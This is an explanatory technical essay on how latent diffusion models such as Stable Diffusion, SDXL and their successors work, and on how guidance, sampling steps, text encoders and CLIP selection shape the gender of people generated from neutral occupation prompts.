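A colour picture of 512 × 512 pixels consists of 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 numbers. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of f = 8, the latent grid has 512/8 = 64 cells per side. With four channels, the latent has 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers, which is 48 times fewer. In general, a latent with c channels has 3f²/c times fewer numbers than the picture.

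Diffusion then works as it does on pixels, except that the program mixes the noise into z instead of x:

L = E‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t)‖²

Here z_t is the noisy latent, and researchers often call the network ε_θ the denoiser. The decoder runs only once, after the last step.

Rombach and colleagues compared pixel and latent models of equal size at inpainting, which means filling in a masked part of a picture. With f = 4 and three channels, the latent has one-sixteenth as many numbers as the picture, but the latent model trained only about three times as fast as the pixel model and generated 512 × 512 pixel pictures about five times as fast.

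### How the prompt reaches the picture

The denoiser in the paper is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the grid in stages and enlarges it again, with links that carry detail across. To make it follow a prompt, Rombach and colleagues inserted cross-attention layers, through which every cell of the grid can draw on every token of the prompt:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

Q = W_Q · φ(z_t), K = W_K · τ(y), V = W_V · τ(y)

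In these formulas, y is the prompt and τ(y) is the text encoder's output, one vector per token. φ(z_t) is the U-Net's current description of the noisy latent, one vector per cell. The learned matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V give each cell a query (a row of Q) and each token a key and a value (rows of K and V). The dot product of a query and a key, divided by the square root of their length d, is a score for how relevant the token is to the cell. The softmax function turns a cell's scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the cell receives the weighted average of the tokens' values.

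Take the prompt "a photo of a nurse". Suppose that for a cell where a face is forming, the scaled score is 2.5 for "nurse", 0.5 for "photo" and 0 for the other words. The exponentials of these scores are 12.18, 1.65 and three times 1, which add up to 16.83, so "nurse" gets a weight of 12.18/16.83, or 72 per cent. For a cell in the background, suppose the score is 1.5 for "photo" and 0.5 for "nurse". The weights are then:

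| Cell | a | photo | of | a | nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 6% | 10% | 6% | 6% | 72% |
| Background | 11% | 49% | 11% | 11% | 18% |

These scores are invented. A real prompt also includes markers and padding, up to 77 tokens in the paper's text model. The denoiser repeats the calculation in many layers at every step. Each layer uses different matrices, and the queries change as the image forms.

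The face cell now receives a vector that is mostly the value of "nurse". Training shaped that value to help predict the noise in captioned pictures, so it can carry information about uniforms, hospital corridors and, if most of the nurses in the training pictures were women, female faces. The word can therefore influence the gender of the person generated, even though none of the prompt's five words refers to gender. The attention weights alone don't reveal this influence, because they show how strongly a region draws on "nurse" but not which features the word contributes.

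In the paper's design, each block of the U-Net also contains a self-attention layer, which updates each cell of the grid using information from the other cells. This layer, rather than cross-attention, makes the parts of a person consistent with each other. If the random starting noise makes a beard likely in one cell, the hairline in the cells above it can change to match.

### How much compression works best

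Rombach and colleagues trained six models on ImageNet, with downsampling factors from 1 (plain pixels) to 32. Each had just under 400 million parameters and trained on one A100 processor for 2 million steps. The second column of the table shows the grid for a 256 × 256-pixel picture. The third shows the FID of real pictures after encoding and decoding, without diffusion.

| Factor f | Grid | FID of rebuilt pictures | Pictures per training step |
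|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 × 256 | no autoencoder | 7 |
| 2 | 128 × 128 | 0.16 | 9 |
| 4 | 64 × 64 | 0.58 | 40 |
| 8 | 32 × 32 | 1.14 | 64 |
| 16 | 16 × 16 | 5.15 | 112 |
| 32 | 8 × 8 | 31.83 | 112 |

Factors of 4 to 16 gave the best balance between speed and quality. The models with f = 1 and f = 2 improved slowly, while the one with f = 32 soon stopped improving. The f = 32 result is unsurprising given the third column, since a generator can hardly produce better pictures than its decoder.

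After 2 million steps each, the f = 8 model's FID was 38 points better than the pixel model's. But the f = 8 model had processed 128 million pictures and the pixel model only 14 million, because small latents leave room in memory for larger batches. The gap therefore shows what a developer gains on the same hardware, and a pixel model with nine times as much training might close much of it. The researchers found a similar pattern when they compared models at equal computing time.

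### The text-to-image model

To generate images from text, Rombach and colleagues trained a 1.45-billion-parameter model on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images. They trained its text encoder, a transformer, together with the denoiser, so the model learned all its word associations from these image-caption pairs. Training ran for 390,000 steps of 680 pairs each, or about 265 million pairs in total, which is less than one pass through the collection.

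On MS-COCO, guidance at a scale of 1.5 improved the model's FID from 23.31 to 12.63, nearly as good as GLIDE's 12.24. It also raised the Inception score from 20.0 to 30.3.

The researchers measured the tradeoff in using guidance on ImageNet, with another of their models. They used precision, roughly the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones, and recall, the share of real pictures that the generated ones come close to. A guidance scale of 1.5 raised precision from 0.71 to 0.87 but lowered recall from 0.62 to 0.48. The paper's sample pictures for written prompts used a scale of 10, so its best FID comes from a model using much weaker guidance than the samples did.

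### The question the researchers left open

Rombach and colleagues warned that deep learning tends to reproduce or worsen biases in its data. They expected diffusion models to cover the data better than generative adversarial networks do, but their own system combines a diffusion model with an adversarially trained autoencoder. They called the extent to which this combination misrepresents the data "an important research question".

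On FFHQ, a collection of portrait photographs, Rombach and colleagues' model had a recall of 0.50. By this measure, about half of the real portraits had no close counterpart among the generated ones. Recall depends on the test settings and the number of samples, so the figure isn't an exact count. They did not examine whether the portraits without a counterpart differed from the rest in age, gender or skin colour.

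The autoencoder could also distort pictures of people on its own. The published scores are averages over ImageNet, which would not show whether the decoder renders dark skin less faithfully than light skin. A researcher could check this by encoding and decoding photographs of people with known skin tones and measuring how the colours change.

### From the paper to Stable Diffusion

In August 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion together with Runway, LMU Munich, LAION and EleutherAI, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 is an all-around improved version*. Users could download the weights (the trained parameters) for free and run the model without content filters.

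Rombach and his co-author Patrick Esser documented version 1 in the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, a technical summary from their research group, CompVis. The autoencoder again has f = 8 and four channels, and the prompt still enters through cross-attention. For the text encoder, the developers used the text half of OpenAI's CLIP instead of training one from scratch, and they froze its parameters while the denoiser trained.

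This gives version 1 two sources of associations. The denoiser was trained on LAION's public image-text pairs, while CLIP had already been trained on a separate collection that OpenAI never published. If the CLIP text encoder's vector for "nurse" is already skewed towards women, researchers cannot find the cause of that skew by searching LAION.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 was also trained on about 2.4 billion image-caption pairs, counting repeats, which is nine times as many as the paper's model. This took about 1.17 million steps of 2,048 pairs each. Training began with small pictures from LAION's English collection and moved on to larger ones. For the later stages, the developers kept only pictures of at least 512 × 512 pixels that a program had rated as attractive and probably free of watermarks. This filter can also change which people the pictures show, which researchers can check because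 LAION is public.

For the prompt "a photo of a nurse", version 1 would work as follows.

1. CLIP's text encoder turns the prompt into 77 vectors of 768 numbers each.
2. The program draws 16,384 random numbers, which form a 64 × 64 grid with four channels.
3. In about 50 steps, the denoiser removes the noise from the grid, with a guidance scale of 7.5 in the model card's example.
4. The decoder turns the finished grid into a picture of 512 × 512 pixels.

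Stable Diffusion's developers say that it may not generate faces and people properly, and that it has trouble with prompts such as "a red cube on top of a blue sphere". Ramesh and colleagues attributed DALL·E 2's similar trouble to the CLIP image embedding. Stable Diffusion doesn't use an image embedding to generate images from text, so information lost in that embedding can't be the only cause of such errors.

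CompVis states in the model card that "white and western cultures are often set as the default". It explains that the training captions were mainly English, so texts and images from communities that use other languages were probably underrepresented. Prompts in other languages also work markedly worse. The card includes no counts of generated people, and CompVis doesn't mention gender in this passage. The developers knew of the problem when they published the weights, but the card doesn't measure how large the skew is.

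Version 2 followed in November 2022 (Meyer, 2022, *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*). It replaced OpenAI's encoder with OpenCLIP, an open counterpart developed by LAION. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* states that the developers trained it on a subset of LAION images chosen for their visual appeal and removed adult content with an automatic filter. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) explains that they relaxed the filter a few weeks later.

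A filter for adult content can also remove harmless pictures of people, so both the encoder and the people in the data may have changed between versions 1 and 2. If an audit finds different skews in the two versions, the difference can't be attributed to either change alone. Stability AI's model card for version 2.1 repeats the sentence about white and western defaults word for word, so it doesn't help separate the effects of the two changes.

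### Where the choice of person happens

DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1 both use CLIP, but Stable Diffusion uses only CLIP's text encoder and generates an autoencoder latent instead of a CLIP image embedding.

| | CLIP image embedding in DALL·E 2 | Autoencoder latent in Stable Diffusion 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | One vector of 1,024 numbers | 64 × 64 grid with four numbers per cell |
| What training rewards | Matching a picture with its caption | Rebuilding the picture |
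| Position of things in the picture | Recorded loosely at best | Recorded cell by cell |
| What the decoder produces from it | Many different pictures | Almost exactly one picture |

A CLIP embedding summarises what a picture depicts, whereas an autoencoder latent stores how it looks. If two photographs show the same doctor, one with her at the left edge of the frame and one with her at the right, their CLIP embeddings will be close because both pictures fit the same captions. Their autoencoder latents will differ in most cells, since the cells that hold her face in one picture hold the wall in the other. The latent of a finished portrait still determines the sitter's apparent gender, but only as the pixels do, through the shapes and colours in certain places.

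Stable Diffusion has no equivalent of DALL·E 2's prior, which can determine much about the person before any drawing starts. Its text encoder gives the same vectors every time for the same prompt, so when one run produces a woman and the next a man, the difference comes from the random numbers and how the denoiser processes them. The denoiser determines which person appears, under the influence of the text encoder, and the decoder runs too late to have much effect. Podell, English and colleagues (2023), in *SDXL*, likewise attribute most of the semantic composition to the diffusion model and only local detail to the autoencoder.

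As with GLIDE, strong guidance should make pictures from the same prompt more alike. If the denoiser associates "nurse" mainly with women, guidance could also reduce the number of men in pictures of nurses.

### SDXL

Stability AI's next major version, SDXL, kept the U-Net design, cross-attention and the autoencoder's architecture, but enlarged nearly everything else. The U-Net grew from about 860 million parameters to 2.6 billion. SDXL encodes the prompt with two text encoders, OpenAI's CLIP and a large OpenCLIP model, and joins their vectors token by token. It also receives a single vector from OpenCLIP that summarizes the whole prompt. This vector describes the text, whereas the output of DALL·E 2's prior specifies a particular picture.

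Podell and colleagues also trained SDXL on smaller pictures. The training of versions 1.4 and 1.5 left out every picture with a side shorter than 512 pixels. For SDXL's data, even a limit of 256 pixels would have excluded 39 per cent of the pictures. The developers kept these pictures and gave the denoiser each picture's original size as an extra input, so that it could learn to associate blur with small originals. Users can then request the look of a large original.

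SDXL has an optional second diffusion model that refines the latent before decoding, which improves detailed backgrounds and human faces. In a test where users chose their favourite from four models, SDXL with this refiner won 48.4 per cent of the votes and SDXL without it won 36.9 per cent. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 won 7.9 and 6.7 per cent. FID scores did not reflect the improvement.

Podell and colleagues published SDXL's weights and code because, they argue, closed models make it hard to assess biases impartially. But they trained the model on what they call an internal dataset. Researchers can count the people in SDXL's pictures but can't compare them with those in its training pictures, so they can't calculate bias amplification as Seshadri and colleagues define it.

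### Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX and the open models since

Stable Diffusion 3 replaced the U-Net with a transformer, as *Redirecting the Flow* (2026) notes. FLUX.1 also uses a transformer instead of a U-Net. It comes from Black Forest Labs, which several of the inventors of latent diffusion founded. Zeng, Luo and colleagues, who ran more than 300 experiments on design choices for text-to-image models, report in *i1* (2026) that most leading systems now combine a transformer with flow matching.

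The table shows what changed in some of the main models. To make comparison easier, the last column gives the latent for a 512 × 512 pixel picture, although the later models usually make larger ones.

| Model | Denoiser | Text encoder | Latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 | U-Net | CLIP | 64 × 64 × 4 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 | U-Net | OpenCLIP | 64 × 64 × 4 |
| SDXL | U-Net | CLIP and OpenCLIP | 64 × 64 × 4 |
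| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Transformer | CLIP models and T5 | 64 × 64 × 16 |
| FLUX.1 | Transformer | CLIP and T5 | 64 × 64 × 16 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | Transformer | Qwen3-VL | 32 × 32 × 64 |

The latents have become less compressed. With 16 channels at f = 8, the ratio 3f²/c falls from 48 to 12, so the latents can hold more of the detail in small lettering and distant faces. Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.0 also has a ratio of 12, but arranges its latent numbers in a quarter as many cells.

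The way the prompt influences the picture has changed more. In cross-attention, the text vectors affect the image vectors but stay the same themselves from the first layer to the last. Stable Diffusion 3 and the Qwen-Image models put text and image tokens into one sequence, where each can affect the other. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes how this works in Qwen-Image, where text and image tokens have separate parameters but share a single attention calculation. The vector for "nurse" can therefore change in response to the half-formed picture, which makes it harder to separate the text encoder's influence from the denoiser's. In a controlled comparison by Zeng and colleagues, this arrangement scored 86.8 on a test of following detailed prompts, against 84.7 for cross-attention. The gain was much larger for rendering long texts.

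Text encoders have moved from CLIP to T5 and then to large language models, many of which can also process images. *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (2026) lists several recent systems of this kind. These encoders learned from far more text than CLIP did, so they have their own associations with "nurse" or "doctor". Results about CLIP's influence on Stable Diffusion 1 may not apply to them.

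Even the distinction between storing how a picture looks and storing what it depicts has become less sharp. Black Forest Labs contrasts "perceptual" latents, as in the original method, with "semantic" ones, which are easier for a generator to learn, and describes a trade-off between ease of learning, image quality and compression. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an autoencoder trained partly to align its latents with the features of a network that recognises content, strictly at first and more loosely later. Its developers also dropped the adversarial loss as largely redundant at their scale. This removes one of the two elements whose combination worried Rombach and colleagues, though the autoencoder could still misrepresent people in other ways.

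*Generative modelling in latent space* (2025) reports that most current generators of images, sound and video use the two-stage design. Some researchers are trying to do without the autoencoder, as in *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026).

Newer systems also include steps, absent from the 2021 design, that could affect who appears. Zeng and colleagues found that training on long captions produces better models, but that these models do worse on short prompts unless the prompts are rewritten at the time of use. Qwen-Image-2.0 has a separate language model that does this rewriting. Its developers took detailed picture descriptions, removed details such as lighting and background, and trained the language model to put them back. Given "a photo of a nurse", such a model might write "a young woman in blue scrubs", and the person's age and gender would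 then be set before the image model starts. Qwen's developers also tuned the image model using automatic scores that reward attractive pictures and good portraits. If those scores favour certain faces, the tuning will make those faces more common. Their report contains no test of either effect.

Open models have become small enough for home computers. Martindale (2026), in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*, reports that Qwen-Image-2.1, a 7-billion-parameter model released in September 2026, can produce a picture in under 30 seconds on a consumer graphics card. Black Forest Labs followed in October with *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), which has 5.6 billion parameters. A compressed build runs on cards with as little as 8 gigabytes of memory, and the company ranks the model above larger open ones in its own tests.

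A researcher who has a model's weights can repeat a run from the same random start, swap one word of the prompt and record what changes inside the network. But Zeng and colleagues found that the developers of most leading open-weight models disclose neither the sources nor the amount of their training data. One exception is Zeng and colleagues' own 3-billion-parameter model, i1, which was trained on 12 public image collections. Three of those collections contain pictures made by other generators, including FLUX and Midjourney, so i1 can learn the skews in those generators' images.

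## How a prompt that names no gender or race becomes a particular person

Who appears in an image generated from the prompt "a photo of a doctor" depends partly on chance, but the odds depend on the model and its settings. Researchers have tried to explain these odds by changing, removing or measuring one part of the system at a time.

### An average over possible people

Let a stand for a kind of person. In the simplest case a is "man" or "woman", but it could also be a combination of gender, race and age. The probability of any picture is then

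p(image | "doctor") = Σ_a p(a | "doctor") · p(image | a, "doctor")

Here p(a | "doctor") is the share of each kind of person among doctors, p(image | a, "doctor") is the probability of that picture among doctors of that kind, and Σ_a sums over all kinds of person. A model that learned its data perfectly would reproduce the shares in it, so if men appear in 70 per cent of the comparable training pictures, it would generate men 70 per cent of the time.

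Such a model would be skewed relative to an equal split but would show no bias amplification. If a real model generates 85 per cent men from the same data, the extra 15 points must have another cause. The network may have learned the data badly, the settings may favour men, or a later selection step may discard more women. The prompt may also differ from the captions of the training pictures the researcher counted.

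### From noise to one person

Because training minimises the average squared error, the denoiser's best estimate is an average over everything the noisy picture could turn out to be. For a noisy picture x_t and the prompt "doctor", the best estimate of the noise is

ε*(x_t) = Σ_a p(a | x_t, "doctor") · ε*_a(x_t)

where ε*_a is the best estimate for doctors of kind a. At the start, x_t is nearly pure noise and contains almost no information about the person, so the weights are 70 per cent for men and 30 for women, and the estimate is a blend of both. Suppose that after some steps the noisy picture is three times as probable for a woman as for a man. The odds of a man fall from 70:30 to 70:90, a probability of about 44 per cent. As the noise comes off, one weight approaches 100 per cent and the other approaches zero. With a perfect network, 70 per cent of runs would end with a man.

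*How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on when this happens. The researchers trained small diffusion models on Biased MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit usually has its own background colour. They could often guess the final colour while the picture was still very noisy. Adding fresh noise at the very beginning or very end of generation hardly changed how often a digit got its usual colour, but adding it in between did. Roos and colleagues caution that this timing may be specific to the coloured digits.

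It is less clear when a person's apparent gender is settled. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, decoded the unfinished latents of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and used CLIP to score how masculine each one looked. Runs with almost identical scores after 15 of the 50 steps ended with very different scores. Either the figure's apparent gender was still open at that point, or CLIP could not detect it through the noise.

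### Models without text or guidance

If the averaging argument is right, a well-trained diffusion model will roughly copy the proportions in its data. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this without interference from prompts in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, using models that take no text and no guidance. They trained the models on two datasets, CelebA, which has more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities labelled for 40 attributes, and DeepFashion, a collection of clothing photographs. They generated 10,000 images at a time and ran the same classifier on these and on real photographs held back from training, so that its errors would affect both sets.

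| Dataset | Average shift, clear-cut attributes | Average shift, graded attributes |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.71 points | 3.25 points |
| DeepFashion | 0.98 points | 4.73 points |

In CelebA, "Male" is one of the clear-cut attributes and "Young" one of the graded ones. The two columns differ largely because of the classifier's cut-off. Suppose a classifier gives each face a youth score from 0 to 100 and labels every face above 50 as young. If 4 per cent of faces score between 49 and 50, and generated faces score one point higher than real ones, the share of "young" faces rises by 4 percentage points. Few faces score near the cut-off for "Male", so the same shift would relabel almost none of them. Counts of age groups in generated pictures are therefore more sensitive to small shifts in score than counts of men and women, even when the same classifier labels every picture.

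Zhang and colleagues also found larger shifts in a smaller diffusion model and in BigGAN, a generative adversarial network. Their measure is an absolute difference, so it doesn't show whether the models favoured the majority. They limit their conclusions to unconditional models trained on these two datasets. Still, the result for "Male" shows that diffusion without text or guidance doesn't have to distort the gender balance much.

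A toy experiment gives a similar result for a model that takes a label as input. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, coloured handwritten digits red or green, with digits standing in for occupations and colours for genders. In the training data, the share of red ranged from 20 per cent for one digit to 80 per cent for another. Without guidance, the shares in the generated images differed from these by about 2 percentage points. The gap grew with guidance.

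### An idealised calculation of guidance

Guidance exaggerates the difference between the network's estimates with and without the prompt. In an idealised version, the finished pictures follow the distribution

p_s(x) ∝ p(x)^(1−s) · p(x | prompt)^s

where p(x) is the probability of a picture without a prompt, s is the guidance scale (1 means no guidance), and ∝ means that a final rescaling makes the probabilities add up to one.

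Suppose that 70 per cent of the people in "doctor" pictures are men, against 50 per cent in unprompted pictures of people. Suppose also that guidance affects all pictures within a group equally, so that only the shares matter. At s = 2, men get a weight of 0.5⁻¹ × 0.7² = 0.98 and women get 0.5⁻¹ × 0.3² = 0.18. The share of men is 0.98/(0.98 + 0.18), or about 84 per cent. At s = 3 it is about 93 per cent. The general rule is easier to read in odds:

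guided odds = prompted odds × (prompted odds ÷ unprompted odds)^(s−1)

If the prompted and unprompted odds are equal, the ratio in brackets is 1 and guidance changes nothing. The table shows the share of men among doctors generated with guidance when the share without guidance is 70 per cent. The last column uses the guidance scale from the example in Stable Diffusion's model card.

| Men in unprompted pictures | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 | s = 7.5 |
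|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 84% | 93% | 99.8% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 70% | 58% | 44% | 7% |

In the bottom row, guidance reduces the share of men even though most of the doctors are men. This happens because men make up a smaller share of the doctors than of the people in unprompted pictures, and guidance exaggerates that difference. So in the idealised calculation, guidance doesn't always favour the majority.

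The shares don't fully determine the result, because pictures within a group differ in how strongly they suggest the prompt. By Bayes' rule, the idealised distribution is also proportional to p(x) · p(prompt | x)^s. In a made-up example, half of the people generated without a prompt are women. Every picture of a man has a probability of 0.5 of matching "doctor", while half of the pictures of women have 0.2 and the other half 0.8. Both groups average 0.5, so without guidance they appear equally often. Setting s = 2 squares the probabilities, so the men's average becomes 0.25 and the women's 0.34, and women make up 58 per cent of the people shown. Kim and colleagues prove that the idealised shares stay constant if every group has the same distribution of these probabilities, not just the same average.

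Guided sampling only approximates the formula. The program applies guidance to noisy pictures at each step, and sharpening a distribution after adding noise gives a different result from sharpening it before. Kim and colleagues therefore distinguish the intended distribution from the one the sampler produces. Their proof extends to the sampler only in a simplified case with normally distributed data.

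### Guidance in real models

For their main test of text-to-image models, Kim and colleagues used the prompt "A photo of the face of a/an [occupation]" with 33 occupations. They generated 300 pictures per occupation at each of five guidance scales, using Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3 and a 9-billion-parameter version of FLUX.2. On FLUX.2, the share of women in an occupation differed by an average of 15.9 percentage points between the scale that produced the most women and the one that produced the fewest. The weights and the prompt were the same, so guidance caused the change.

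The researchers then used four wordings of each prompt to compare results at the lowest and highest guidance scales with US workforce statistics for 25 occupations. The table shows how often guidance increased the share of the gender that holds most jobs in an occupation, and the average increase in those cases.

| Model | Occupations with more men | Occupations with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 75.0% of cases, by 8.4 points | 70.8% of cases, by 5.2 points |
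| FLUX.2 | 96.2% of cases, by 18.2 points | 39.6% of cases, by 13.1 points |

The idealised formula could explain this lopsidedness, because it implies that guidance has no effect on an occupation whose share of women equals the share in unprompted pictures. In the experiment, this share was 61 per cent on Stable Diffusion 3 and 63 per cent on FLUX.2. If 63 per cent of FLUX.2's unprompted people are women, an occupation with 55 per cent women is more male than the baseline, and by the formula a guidance scale of 3 would lower its share of women to about 39 per cent. Guidance can therefore increase the share of men among pictures of engineers or pilots even in a model that produces mostly women when it has no prompt.

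Kim and colleagues inferred the unprompted shares from the turning points instead of counting people in unprompted pictures. But they tested the explanation by shifting the empty prompt's embedding towards "male", which moved the turning points to 52 and 50 per cent. This supports the idea that the unprompted estimate helps set the direction. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 the turning point lay below 50 per cent women and the pattern was noisier, so the three models are not all lopsided in the same direction.

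The way the researchers measured gender is also a problem. They labelled it with CLIP and discarded pictures for which CLIP's confidence was below 70 per cent. Low guidance produces poorer pictures, so the share discarded may vary with the guidance scale.

Roos and colleagues found the same general effect in smaller models. They trained one on portraits in which most young people were women and most old people were men. The generated faces followed this pattern more often as guidance increased. With weak guidance and few denoising steps, the faces followed it less often than the training portraits did.

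Another of their experiments shows guidance pushing pictures away from the average. In their set of digits with ten different background colours, strong guidance drove the colours towards pure red, green, blue and similar shades. The digit 9 lost its usual grey background because grey was the average of all the backgrounds. Guidance can thus remove a category's most common feature if that feature doesn't set the category apart from the rest.

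### More steps, fewer women

Users can also choose how many steps a diffusion model takes to remove noise. Roos and colleagues varied this number from 6 to 250 in Stable Diffusion 2.1, with the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer". They kept pictures with one clearly visible face and used LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, to classify each person as male or not.

As the number of steps increased, the share of men rose from 94.9 to 98.7 per cent, and the share of women fell from about one in 20 to about one in 77. The 98.7 per cent figure, for 250 steps, comes from 673 pictures, which would include about nine women. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but a difference of this size is unlikely to be chance. An automatic measure of picture quality stopped improving early, while the share of men kept rising.

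Roos and colleagues suggest that sampling in few steps causes numerical errors, which shift the pictures away from the distribution the network has learned and towards rarer ones. If so, the skew is already in the trained network, and sampling in few steps hides a little of it. Their other experiments don't fully fit this explanation. In the small models, the number of steps mattered only when the sampler added fresh noise along the way, but in Stable Diffusion it mattered even without added noise.

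The experiment shows that two audits of the same model can disagree because they used different numbers of steps. The effect here is small, since men made up at least 94.9 per cent of the lawyers at every setting. The experiment can't show bias amplification, because the researchers had no count of lawyers in LAION to compare with.

### Is "person" closer to "man" than to "woman"?

The text encoder may also contribute to the skew. If its vector for "a person" is closer to the one for "a man" than to the one for "a woman", the denoiser may treat "a person" and "a man" similarly. Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, tested this with sets of three prompts that differed only in words such as "person", "woman" and "man". They took most of the sentences from image captions and added prompts about professions. Within each set, they generated the images from the same random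 noise.

The researchers measured cosine similarity at three stages: the text embedding, the latent after the last denoising step, and the finished picture, which they compared using CLIP and several other measures. For 418 captions from one collection, the table gives the neutral version's similarity to the feminine version, then to the masculine one.

| Stable Diffusion version | Text embedding | Final latent | Picture, by CLIP |
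|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.909 / 0.931 | 0.770 / 0.798 | 0.794 / 0.808 |
| 2.0 | 0.980 / 0.982 | 0.767 / 0.790 | 0.797 / 0.817 |
| 2.1 | 0.980 / 0.982 | 0.755 / 0.782 | 0.805 / 0.820 |

The neutral version was closer to the masculine one than to the feminine one in every comparison, and the pattern also held for the other captions and the professions. The objects that appeared around a "person" also resembled those around a "man" more than those around a "woman".

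Wu and colleagues conclude that the gender bias originates in the text embedding, but their results don't establish this. The gap between feminine and masculine similarity in the text embedding is 0.022 for version 1.4 and 0.002 for versions 2.0 and 2.1, which use a different encoder. If the text embedding were the main cause, the gap in the final latent should probably have shrunk too, yet it stayed between 0.023 and 0.028. Similarities from different encoders are not strictly comparable, but nothing in the table suggests that a larger gap in the text leads to a larger one in the picture. The researchers also didn't test whether altering the embedding changed the picture.

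Their measure compares whole pictures and does not count men and women, so a neutral picture could be more similar to the masculine one because both show a man or because both have the same background.

### A theorem about text embeddings

Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024), in *Bias Begets Bias*, looked at the question mathematically. Let e be the text encoder, T the length of the denoising process, and L an upper limit on how quickly the denoiser's output changes as the text vector changes. Their theorem begins with the condition

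‖e("nurse") − e("woman nurse")‖ ≤ ε / (L√T)

If it holds, the probability of any feature differs by at most ε between the pictures for the two prompts. For example, if ε = 0.1 and "woman nurse" always produces a woman, at least 90 per cent of the pictures for "nurse" will show women.

The proof follows the denoising process. Two text vectors that are close together lead to similar noise estimates at each step, because L limits how far the estimates can differ. Adding up the squared differences over all steps gives a limit on how far apart the final distributions can be.

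Kuchlous and colleagues describe the closeness that the theorem requires as extremely strong. A network can be very sensitive to small changes in the text. L is then large, and the theorem applies only if the two vectors are almost identical. The theorem shows that an extreme embedding would force a skew, but not that a vector slightly closer to "woman nurse" than to "man nurse" leads to slightly more women.

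Kuchlous and colleagues also compared CLIP embeddings with pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 for 146 professions. Professions whose embeddings were closer to the male version tended to have more men in the pictures, but the correlation was mild. The training data, LAION, could have caused this correlation, since an imbalance in the training pictures can affect the generated pictures directly. They also used CLIP to sort the pictures by gender, so its associations could have influenced both the embeddings and the gender counts.

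To separate the effect of the embedding from that of the training data, they trained a small diffusion model from scratch on a balanced set of pictures generated by Stable Diffusion, with 6,000 of men and 6,000 of women for each of the categories "nurse", "philosopher" and "person". The text vectors came from an older word embedding in which "nurse" is closer to "woman" (a cosine similarity of 0.441) than to "man" (0.255). "Philosopher" is closer to "man" (0.290) than to "woman" (0.176), and "person" is about equally close to both.

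| Prompt | Usable pictures | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 109 | 59.6% |
| Person | 139 | 50.4% |
| Philosopher | 130 | 44.6% |

The images of both occupations leaned toward the gender their embeddings were closer to, which fits the idea that a denoiser applies some of what it has learned about "woman" to words with similar vectors. But the samples are small. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 50 to 69 per cent for the share of women among nurses, and about 47 to 64 per cent for the share of men among philosophers, which includes an even split.

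The researchers also discarded many blurred or unclear pictures, including more than a third of those for "nurse". If one gender was harder to recognise at 64 × 64 pixels, this alone could have shifted the shares. They trained only one model, so chance differences between training runs could also explain the result. The experiment makes it plausible that an embedding alone can cause a skew, but the effect needs a larger test.

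### Choosing pictures by their CLIP score

DALL·E and DALL·E 2 both use CLIP to choose among candidates. Any effect this has on the people shown must be inferred from how CLIP scores pictures of different people.

Kuchlous and colleagues collected photographs of male and female doctors and nurses from Google Images and compared each one with the words "doctor" and "nurse". The average similarity to "doctor" was 0.800 for photographs of men and 0.780 for photographs of women. For "nurse", the averages were 0.772 for men and 0.833 for women. Both comparisons used the same photographs, so a difference in picture quality can't explain why the order reversed.

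If CLIP scores generated pictures in the same way, choosing the highest-scoring picture will favour male doctors and female nurses. Suppose that half of the candidate pictures for "doctor" show men, and that a picture of a man outscores one of a woman 60 per cent of the time. With two candidates, both show men in 25 per cent of cases and only one does in 50 per cent. The chosen picture therefore shows a man in 25 + 0.6 × 50 = 55 per cent of cases.

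The same reasoning may apply to age, clothing and other features that make someone look like a typical doctor, although the comparison covered only gender. With DALL·E's 512 candidates, the result depends on the highest scores, so a group with a lower average could still be selected often if its scores varied more. A direct test would count the people in each group before and after selection.

### Other occupations, models and wordings

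Results for lawyers do not generalize to other occupations. Rahman and colleagues tested prompts for lawyers, librarians and scientists in Stable Diffusion 1.5 at many guidance scales. Images of lawyers had consistently high masculinity scores, images of librarians had consistently low ones, and images of scientists scored close to the middle. For each prompt, the table shows the largest distance from an even score of 0.5 at any scale, with its margin of uncertainty. The greatest possible distance is 0.5.

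| Prompt | Direction | Largest distance from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Masculine | 0.367 to 0.468 |
| Librarian | Feminine | 0.405 to 0.506 |
| Scientist | Close to even | 0.068 to 0.168 |

These numbers come from a fast statistical model that the researchers trained to predict Stable Diffusion's results, but the actual images showed the same pattern. The scores are CLIP's average confidence that the person pictured looks masculine, not percentages of men. The prompts also differed in more than occupation. The librarian prompt described someone "friendly" in a "cozy" library, and the scientist prompt included a lab coat and goggles.

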